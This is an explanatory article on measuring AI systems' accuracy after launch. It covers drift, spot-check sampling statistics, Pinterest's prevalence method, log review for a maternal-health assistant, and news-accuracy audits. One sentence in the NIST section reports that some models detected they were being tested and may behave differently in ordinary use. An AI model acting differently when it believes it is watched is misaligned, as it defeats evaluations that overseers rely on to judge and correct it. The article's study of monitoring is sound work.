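# Monitoring the accuracy of AI systems after launch: spot-checks, user verification rates and usage analysis

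## Why accuracy is measured again after launch

Developers test an AI system before they release it, but the score only describes how the system performed that day on questions the testers chose. Monitoring accuracy after launch means measuring how often the system gives wrong answers while people use it, and watching for changes from week to week. Software engineers have long monitored their products for crashes and slow replies, but an AI system's answers can get worse while everything else keeps running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes such cases as silent failures, in which the system stays online and returns valid-looking responses without an error message.

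If an AI assistant answers 100,000 questions from the public in a week and 5,000 of the answers are wrong by some stated standard, its error rate is 5%. All the requests it receives in a given period are its traffic. A slice is a part of the traffic that shares a property, such as every question about tax or every question in Spanish, and its error rate can be far from the average. In practice, the people who run an assistant don't know exactly how many answers are wrong, because nobody grades every answer. Monitoring helps them estimate that number and notice when it changes.

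### What a deployed system consists of

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. People use a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, tools, servers and an interface. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a company can make after launch into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, including any compression that makes them cheaper to run. The system layer holds the instructions placed before each conversation (the system prompt), the filters that screen requests, the search component that fetches documents, the tools, the rules that decide which model handles a request, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot app and the API, the programming interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to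 the model.

Accuracy can change even when the model's weights don't. Suppose an engineer saves money by having the search component fetch three documents instead of ten. The model now has less material to write from, and some answers that used to be right come out wrong. The company may also send some questions to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for one of its models, safeguards redirect some questions from the more capable Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. An error rate measured only on Fable 5 would not cover the answers those users receive from Opus 5.

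The organization that deploys an AI model, such as a bank or a hospital, often did not build it and usually reaches it through an API. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the API's address. The deployer's product may then lose accuracy, refuse requests that it used to handle, or produce output that other programs cannot read, even though the deployer has changed nothing.

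### Four sources of change

Accuracy can move because the model changes, because the software around it changes, because people ask different questions, or because the facts change.

A developer can change the model behind a name without changing the name. Google Cloud tells customers that an auto-updated alias, a name that stands in for one of its Gemini models, always points to the latest stable version. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A shop that had built its help assistant on that name would have gone through all ten without editing its own code.

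Outsiders have trouble seeing how often this happens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models. Each time, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first piece of its reply. They counted 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year of observation, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked companies about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly; xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. A shift in these probabilities is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a new model or new servers, or whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

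The software around the model changes too, sometimes for only one group of users. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its apps, but these updates do not apply to the API, according to its *System prompts*, so the same model can behave differently in the two places. Such edits can go wrong. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using xAI's chatbot Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

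Then there are the users and their questions. In its Economic Index report of June, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions surged just before the US filing deadline of 15 April, and that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A rush of this kind can raise the error rate of a system that has not changed at all. Suppose that in an ordinary week the assistant receives 10,000 tax questions and gets 14% of them wrong, and receives 90,000 other questions and gets 4% wrong:

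1,400 + 3,600 = 5,000 wrong answers, or 5%.

In the week before the deadline the tax questions rise to 30,000 and the others fall to 70,000, with the same error rate in each slice:

4,200 + 2,800 = 7,000 wrong answers, or 7%.

The users get 2,000 more wrong answers, but an engineer who compared the old and new versions of the software would find no difference.

Slower shifts have the same effect. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Anthropic's app between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic (2026) attributed part of the fall to students' winter holidays. New sign-ups had also brought in more casual users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that trends in overall use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot came from differences between people who had joined at different times, and that individual users had not changed their habits in the same way. A change in a company's usage totals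 may therefore reflect the arrival of new customers rather than a change in how existing customers behave.

Finally, facts about the world change. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, describes answers that still gave Olaf Scholz as Germany's Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office in 2025. The same answer had been correct that spring. Developers can patch such gaps through the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for version 4.7, which had newer training data.

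Drift is the general term for a change over time in the requests, the system's behaviour, or what counts as a correct answer.

### Testing and monitoring

Tests before launch use chosen questions, a controlled setting and an answer key. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) consider such tests valuable but give several reasons why they fall short. A model can respond differently to the same input. No test set reproduces the variety of real conversations. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

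Developers can narrow the gap between test results and performance after launch by making the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from such tests with about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four launches. The forecasts concern misbehaviour rather than accuracy, and the conversations exclude business accounts and API traffic. Even so, checking the forecasts required measurements after launch.

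A repeated test puts the same fixed questions to the system at intervals after launch. Since the questions stay the same, a change in the score points to the model, the software or chance. In the best-known early case, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. With that much variation between runs, a small dip may be due to chance. In the first trial of *GardenBench* (2026), a lightweight daily test, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since release. The timing suggests a possible link, but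 a single slight dip is weak evidence for one.

Cost is also an obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues report that an earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A fixed set of test questions also can't reflect a surge in tax questions from users, since it contains as many in April as in October. Its scores can mislead when facts change. If the answer key dates from early 2025 and lists Scholz as German Chancellor, an assistant loses a mark for correctly answering "Merz".

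Monitoring uses real traffic, so all four sources of change can affect its results. However, real questions come without an answer key, and the effects of the four sources are mixed together. Using both methods helps to separate them. If the error rate in real traffic rises from 5% to 7% while the score on the fixed questions stays the same, the cause is more likely a change in the questions than a change in the model.

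### Three kinds of evidence

The operators of the assistant that receives 100,000 questions a week can learn about its errors in three ways, some of which require more inference than others.

In a spot-check, a team grades a random sample of the system's real answers. Suppose a grader checks 400 of a week's 100,000 answers and finds 20 wrong. The team has observed only that 20 answers failed the grader's standard. It can infer that about 5,000 of the week's answers were wrong, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. This inference assumes that the sample was random and that the grader judged correctly. Unlike user verification rates and usage analysis, a spot-check directly checks whether answers are right.

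Operators can measure how often users check an AI assistant's answers. If users open the linked source for 8,000 of a week's 100,000 answers, the verification rate is 8%. A click suggests that the user compared the answer with the source, but some users open links out of curiosity, and others check answers in a book, which the log doesn't record. The rate doesn't measure how many answers are wrong, but it helps operators judge how much harm wrong answers can do. Suppose 5,000 of the week's answers are wrong. If users open the source equally often for right and wrong answers, they don't open it for 4,600 of the wrong ones.

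Companies can also watch usage signals, such as ratings, complaints, or users who rephrase a question straight after an answer. Suppose thumbs-down clicks rise from 600 one week to 900 the next. More errors could explain the increase, but so could slower replies, a change of tone, a more visible button or an influx of new users. Complaints also miss some errors, because users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to report it. Usage signals are therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, but they take little effort to collect and cover all traffic, so they help companies decide where to spot-check next.

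### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest public account of how hard this is in practice is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers released up to June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

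- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Accuracy belongs mainly under functionality, and the study of what users do with the answers under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the topic.

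In the functionality category, participants complained that they lacked good reference answers, the judgements against which a grader marks an output (often called ground truth). After launch, these are often late, expensive or impossible to get. For the assistant above, someone would have to establish the right answer to each of the 400 sampled questions before marking could begin, and repeat this the following week.

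Missing baselines are a related gap. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" If nobody measured the error rate in the first week, nobody can tell from a 5% error rate in the twentieth week whether accuracy has improved or declined. Participants also wanted thresholds, so that a deviation of a stated size would trigger a review or a correction.

The report lists detecting drift as a barrier, meaning a known problem without a settled solution. It is difficult even to notice that incoming data differ from the data before launch, and participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale. They also asked about teams that quickly fix the problems they find. Each fix changes the system, so its error record reflects both the drift and the fixes.

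The report lists telemetry, the data that a system automatically collects about its own use, as underused. It supports this weakly, with one workshop remark that practitioners should be "thinking more deeply" about what the data show about usage patterns. This is typical of the report's evidence. The workshop remarks are anonymous and come from the organisers' notes, because nobody recorded the sessions. They are a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but they do not measure how often deployed systems lose accuracy or by how much.

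NIST does not prescribe a method either. *New Report*, its announcement of 9 March 2026, describes the main contribution as identifying, organising and documenting the challenges, together with the views of experts. Participants had repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor, and the report includes that request. Many tools already exist, but few have been publicly tested in live use. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine report a test in live production.

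## Estimating an error rate from spot-checks

Participants in NIST's workshops wanted baselines so they could tell whether accuracy had changed. A team can establish one by grading a random sample of its system's answers. But the result means little unless the team also states which answers the percentage covers, what counts as one unit, and how it drew the sample.

### Which answers the rate describes

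The population is all the answers that an estimate describes, such as every answer the assistant gave to the public last week. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states its population clearly, although its figures are pre-release forecasts of disallowed content, not accuracy. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, excluded those with images or other media, and sampled uniformly from the rest. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with the new model would violate its harassment policy. That estimate doesn't cover users who opted out or conversations with media, where the rate could be higher or lower.

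A sample of real users' conversations can still be a poor guide to the average error rate. OpenAI deliberately built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and it warns in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that error rates on these benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic". A sample drawn from last month's complaints has the same problem.

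### Answers, claims, conversations and tasks

The unit is the thing that a grader marks as right or wrong. Suppose 100 answers contain ten factual claims each, and ten of the 1,000 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 1%, but the share of answers containing an error is 10% if the false claims are in ten different answers and 1% if they are all in one. If the 100 answers came from 20 conversations of five answers each, ten wrong answers could affect as few as two conversations (10%) or as many as ten (50%).

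OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows two of these rates side by side. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The newer model's error rate was therefore 65% lower by the first measure and 78% lower by the second, so a company that published only one measure could choose the more flattering one.

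OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, because most responses contain many claims. The gap in the chart is smaller than this suggests. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims each, so if errors were independent, a 4.5% rate per claim would put an error in about 29% of responses (1 − 0.955^7.5). The reported rate per response is only 4.8%, presumably because it counts only major errors and because false claims tend to cluster in the same response.

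For an AI agent that books a trip or repairs a program, the natural unit to grade is the completed task. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps will make at least one in about 18% of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.99^20), if mistakes are independent. It may notice and correct some of them, so grading only the steps will not show how many tasks failed.

The best unit for counting errors depends on what people do with the output. A lawyer who files a document with one invented citation is in trouble even if the other citations are real, so the document is a better unit in that case than the claim. The examples below use the answer as the unit.

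### What the random draw adds

The simplest design is a simple random sample. Software numbers the week's 100,000 answers and draws 400 at random, so every answer is equally likely to be chosen. As in the earlier example, the grader finds 20 errors.

On their own, those 400 grades prove very little. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what a partial audit establishes without assumptions about the ungraded outputs. Here, the other 99,600 answers could all be right or all be wrong, so between 20 and 99,620 answers are wrong.

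Drawing the sample at random narrows the range of plausible error rates. If half of the week's answers were wrong, a random sample of 400 would almost never contain as few as 20 errors. This reasoning fails if the grader takes the first 400 answers on Monday morning, because people who write then may ask different questions from those who write later in the week.

### The margin of error

Write n for the number of graded answers, x for the number of errors and p for their ratio. The estimate is p = 20/400 = 5%. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

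standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 1.09 percentage points.

The simplest 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 2.9% to 7.1%. This method works badly when errors are rare. If the grader finds no errors at all, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the team had proved the system perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate under which the observed count would not be surprising:

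centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 errors in 400 the centre is 5.43% and the half-width 2.17 points, so the interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. In a week of 100,000 answers, that means between 3,300 and 7,600 wrong ones.

If the team repeated the procedure every week, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples. If the grader wrongly passes a fifth of the errors, the interval will be too low, and a bigger sample will not correct it.

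The volume of traffic hardly affects the precision of the estimate unless the sample covers a large part of it. A sample of 400 gives almost as precise an estimate for ten million answers as for 100,000. But if a hospital's internal assistant gives only 800 answers in a week and the team grades 400 of them, only the other half is uncertain. The standard error for that week is then multiplied by √(1 − 400/800), which reduces it from 1.09 percentage points to 0.77.

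The larger figure applies if the hospital wants to know how the assistant handles questions of this kind in general, because the week's 800 questions are themselves a sample. NIST drew the same distinction for tests in a second report, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider set of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

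These formulas also assume that the graded answers are independent. A team may find it easier to get its 400 grades by drawing 80 conversations and grading all five answers in each, but a misunderstanding in the first answer often leads to errors in the next four. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the 400 grades give about as much precision as 222 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 1.5 points.

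### When the grader finds no errors

Suppose a grader checks 300 answers and all of them are correct. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% is therefore only just compatible with the result at the usual 5% threshold, and anything much higher is not. As a rule of thumb, after n correct answers in a row the upper 95% limit is 3/n. (The Wilson interval, which also allows for surprises in the other direction, puts it slightly higher, at 1.3%.)

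If a team grades 300 answers and finds no errors, the system could still be giving about 1,000 wrong answers in a week of 100,000. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the team would have to grade about 30,000 answers without finding an error.

### How many answers it takes to see a change

Comparing two periods takes far more grading than describing one, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose the true rate rises from p₁ to p₂. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It needs about

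n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

graded answers in each period. For a rise from 5% to 7%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

At three minutes per answer, that is 110 hours of grading for each period. The difference in the denominator is squared, so small changes are very expensive to detect and large ones are fairly cheap:

| Rise in the error rate | Graded answers needed in each period |
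|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | about 8,200 |
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |

A team that grades 400 answers a week would usually notice if the error rate doubled. It would detect a rise from 5% to 7% only about 22% of the time, even though that rise means 2,000 more wrong answers every week. When such a team reports "no significant change", the result mostly reflects its small sample. Pooling several weeks into one period makes small changes easier to detect, but the team notices them later. Comparing every week with the one before also eventually produces false alarms, so repeated comparisons need a different kind of test.

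### Grading more of the risky answers

Teams often know in advance where errors are likely. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers concern high-risk topics, and 30% of those answers are wrong, compared with only 2% of the rest. The team doesn't know these rates yet, but it suspects that high-risk answers are wrong more often. A simple random sample of 400 answers would contain only about 40 high-risk ones.

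In a stratified sample, the team divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Say it grades 200 answers from each group and finds 60 errors among the high-risk answers and four among the rest. Adding these up gives 64 errors in 400, or 16%. That figure is misleading, because half of the sample is high-risk and only a tenth of the traffic is. The team has to weight each group's rate by its share of the traffic:

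0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.0% + 1.8% = 4.8%.

The standard error uses the squares of the same shares:

√(0.10² × 0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.90² × 0.02 × 0.98/200) = 0.95 points.

A simple random sample of 400 answers would have a standard error of 1.07 points, and matching the stratified sample's precision would take about 510 answers. Stratifying improves the estimate of the overall rate modestly and the estimate for the high-risk group much more, as the table shows for four ways to allocate 400 grades.

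| Design | High-risk answers graded | Standard error, all answers | Standard error, high-risk answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | 1.07 points | about 7.2 points |
| Proportional to group size | 40 | 0.98 points | 7.2 points |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 0.95 points | 3.2 points |
| Neyman allocation | 107 | 0.86 points | 4.4 points |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It sets each group's sample in proportion to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate, so large groups and groups with error rates closer to 50% get more grades. This requires the team to know the error rates before measuring them, so Choi and colleagues first run a pilot of ten outputs per group. They add half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each group's pilot result, because a group with no errors in its first ten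 outputs would otherwise appear to have no variation. They then count the pilot outputs as known and use the second round to estimate the remainder, rather than averaging the two sets of grades, because the pilot influenced how many more outputs they graded.

Checking equal numbers of answers from each group can give a less accurate estimate than not grouping the answers at all. Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 answer 8,000 multiple-choice questions and state its confidence in each answer, then grouped the answers by confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The answers were spread very unevenly across confidence levels, so some groups were tiny. With equal numbers from each group, the audit estimates were typically off by 4.56 points from the true accuracy of 80.5%. With numbers proportional to group size, they were off by 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 answers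 would have been off by about 2.8 points.

The models in that experiment often overstated their confidence, but this did not bias the estimates, because the confidence score only sorted answers into groups and the estimates came from random samples within each group. Similarly, if a team chooses groups using any other risk score, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how much weighting matters. Three AI models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by a rough risk score, took all of the 500 riskiest, and sampled 500 from each of five lower bands of roughly 9,000 translations each. A panel of three language models found major errors in 207 of the 3,000, or 6.9%. Weighting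 the results by the size of each band gave an estimate of 2.9% for the whole collection, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.5%.

The 500 riskiest translations had a major-error rate of 28%, against 1.4% to 4.6% in the other bands. But they accounted for only 140 of the estimated 1,363 major errors, because the other bands contained far more translations. A reviewer who read only the riskiest 500 would have missed about 90% of the major errors.

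Some teams keep the two kinds of sample separate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, reports separate rates for a sample that represents the traffic and a sample enriched with turns that call for memory, because a pooled rate would describe neither. Separate rates are safer when a team no longer knows how likely each answer was to be sampled, because it cannot compute the weights needed to combine the samples.

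If a language model has already graded all the answers, the team can also stratify by how well the model predicts human grades. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most human reviews when the model predicts well in some areas and badly in others. People can then spend less time confirming grades the model gets right.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used risk-weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this system. The system doesn't measure whether an AI model's answers are correct, but the statistical problem is the same: most items are fine, grading is expensive, and the company wants an unbiased rate every day.

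Prevalence here means the share of the day's views that went to violating content. A post with 10,000 views therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a post with one. The system first gives each post a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The constant ensures that even a post with a score near zero has some chance of selection. The system then draws posts with probability proportional to their weights, and a language model labels each one as violating (1) or not (0). Finally, the system divides by the selection probabilities to undo the effect of the uneven draw:

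prevalence = Σ(views × label ÷ probability) / Σ(views ÷ probability).

The same formula works for an assistant's answers. Each answer usually has one reader, so "views" is 1, and the label records whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a risk model gives the 10,000 high-risk answers a score of 0.9 and the other 90,000 a score of 0.1, and ignore the small constant. The two groups have equal total weight, so a sample of 400 will contain about 200 of each, as in the stratified example. With 60 errors in the first group and four in the second, the estimate is

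(60/0.9 + 4/0.1) / (200/0.9 + 200/0.1) = 106.7/2,222 = 4.8%.

A risk score for each answer thus serves the same purpose as the two strata, and the team doesn't have to choose a boundary between groups. Pinterest also stores each sampled post's views by country, post age and the part of the site where people saw it, so one sample can yield separate rates for each.

In three policy areas, using the risk scores made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. But giving the scores too much influence can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, which filled a fifth of the sample with violations but made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. The interval widened because a few low-scoring posts had entered the sample despite a very small chance of selection,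 and each therefore had a very large weight in the estimate. When they made the risk scores less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value in relative terms.

The language model that labels the posts makes mistakes, and for rare violations its false alarms matter most. Suppose one view in 1,000 goes to violating content and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless views. About half of what it flags will be harmless, and the measured prevalence will be nearly double the true one. Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically retests the model on examples labelled by policy experts. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but corrects it once the false-alarm rate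 reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in each of the three areas. It can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% by comparing one seven-day average with another. If an assistant had a 5% error rate, a relative rise of 6% would bring the rate to 5.3%. By the formula above, a team would need to grade about 85,000 answers in each period to detect that rise, and few organisations could pay people to grade that many every week.

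Collecting more labels only partly steadies the daily figure. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, ambiguous labelling decisions and shifts in the topics people view move it more than sampling error does. Pinterest keeps the prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

### Reading logs to find failures

Some reviews of real conversations are meant to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. MATRI, an assistant that went live in January 2026, answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care over WhatsApp in India, in English, Hindi and Assamese. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a weekly review of its conversations to discover recurring failures and improve the system. They state that they did not use the review to estimate an accuracy or safety rate for the deployment.

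Each week the reviewers filter the conversations, remove duplicates and set aside greetings and acknowledgements. They look for emergencies the assistant may have missed, needless warnings, and technical faults such as wrong calculations, slow replies or failure to use what the user said earlier. They write down recurring patterns with examples and recommend changes.

This is a sensible way to find problems, but several of its features would make an error rate unreliable. Removing duplicate messages can distort the rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages ask the same question and all get the same wrong answer. The other 950 messages are all different, and ten of them get wrong answers. The error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, but after removing duplicates the reviewers see 11 errors in 951 messages, or 1.2%. The reviewers also changed their procedure as they learned of new kinds of failure, so a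 rising count could mean that they had become better at spotting failures. Finally, Jha and colleagues did not treat the reviewers' risk labels as equivalent to a clinician's verdict.

A random sample is a poor way to discover faults. If a fault spoils ten of the week's 100,000 answers, a sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of containing one of them. Reviewers who search the logs for distressed replies or odd calculations may find the fault in an afternoon, although they won't know how common it is. The two methods work well in sequence. For example, once reviewers have found that the assistant miscalculates due dates, the team can pull all the answers that contain a due date and grade a random sample of those.

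### Rare errors that do serious harm

An error rate counts a misspelt name and a missed emergency equally. Jha and colleagues' offline tests of MATRI show how much this can hide. The team's maternal health experts wrote 150 patient profiles and decided whether each patient needed emergency care, same-day care, or neither. MATRI then handled a total of 450 messages based on these profiles, in three languages.

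The system was wrong about whether the patient needed care in 55 cases, an error rate of 12.2%. In 24 of them it recommended unnecessary care. In the other 31, or 11.5% of the 270 cases that required care, it didn't recommend any. Of those 31, 27 were same-day cases (20% of 135) and four were emergencies (3% of 135). The 12.2% doesn't include another 14 emergencies in which the system recommended care but understated the urgency.

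The most important figure here, four in 135, is also the least certain. Its Wilson interval is 1.2% to 7.4%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 135 cases come from only 45 patients, each in three languages.

Teams therefore need a severity scale as well as a standard of correctness. Metzger's scale has two levels. A minor error is worth correcting but doesn't mislead the reader about the main meaning, while a major one changes the meaning or leaves out something essential. On this scale, 9.3% of the translations had only minor errors and 2.9% had major ones. For their expert reviews, Jha and colleagues used four levels, from no meaningful harm to a critical risk such as a missed emergency. The rating depends on the worst plausible harm if the user follows the answer as it stands.

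The severity levels can be combined into a single score by giving each a weight. Suppose that in one week 4.9% of answers contain a minor error and 0.1% a critical one, and that in the next week the figures are 4.0% and 1.0%. The plain error rate is 5% both times. If a critical error counts as much as 50 minor ones, the score per 100 answers rises from 9.9 to 54. If it counts as much as five, the score rises only from 5.4 to 9. The weighted score reflects a deterioration that the plain rate does not, but the size of the increase depends on a judgement about harm that can't be made from the sample alone. A team that uses such a score should fix the weights in advance and publish the separate rates next to it.

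For the assistant with 20 errors in 400 answers, a report might look like this:

| Severity | Errors found in 400 | Estimated rate | 95% Wilson interval | Wrong answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 17 | 4.25% | 2.7% to 6.7% | 2,700 to 6,700 |
| Serious | 3 | 0.75% | 0.3% to 2.2% | 300 to 2,200 |
| Critical | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.0% | 0 to 950 |
| All errors | 20 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% | 3,300 to 7,600 |

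The grader found no critical errors, but the sample can't rule out several hundred of them a week. Grading more answers at random would narrow this range only slowly. If the team has good reason to think that critical errors occur only in answers about medicines, and those make up 2% of the traffic, it can draw a separate sample of 300 from those answers. If all 300 are free of critical errors, their rate of critical errors is probably below 1%, which is at most about 20 critical errors in a week of 100,000 answers. That limit holds only if critical errors don't occur elsewhere, so the team should keep grading some of the other answers.

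## What counts as a correct answer and who decides

A random sample only gives a useful error rate if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is hard because people mean several things by "correct". An answer is factually correct if its statements were true when the system gave it. It is supported if the source it cites contains its claims. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion, and useful if it helps with what the reader asked.

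An answer can pass one of these standards and fail another. DW and 21 other public broadcasters collected examples in 2025. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article supported the claim, but the claim was nearly 20 years out of date. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both of ChatGPT's numbers were real, but leaving out the 29 made them badly misleading. When Lithuania's LRT asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave some facts about tariffs but didn't address the calculation.

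Refusals need their own category, because a system that refused every question would have an error rate of zero.

### How the standard changes the result

The broadcasters' examples come from an audit that the BBC ran with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions about current news to the free versions of four assistants. Some broadcasters added their own questions. Then 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

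The journalists rated answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a view that the source doesn't contain). For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. For the 30 shared questions, the table shows the share of answers with significant issues.

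| Significant issues with | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five criteria | 45% | 37% | 36% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |
| Context | 14% | 23% | 10% | 13% | 10% |

In its press summary, the EBU (2025) described Gemini as the worst performer, with more than double the rate of the other assistants. That is true of the top row, but on accuracy alone the four assistants are nearly tied. Copilot does well on sourcing but worst on context, probably because it writes the shortest answers. If minor issues count too, the overall figure rises from 45% to 81%. An editor could call 20%, 45% or 81% of the same answers faulty, depending on the standard.

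Gemini's sourcing score may also partly reflect how the broadcasters worded their questions. They began each one with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited claims to a news organisation without a link to support the attribution. DW and the other broadcasters suspect that the instruction encouraged these unsupported attributions. If so, ordinary users would see fewer of them, because they rarely add such an instruction.

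The second audit found an even wider gap between correct answers and supported ones. The New York Times commissioned the AI start-up Oumi to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked websites did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

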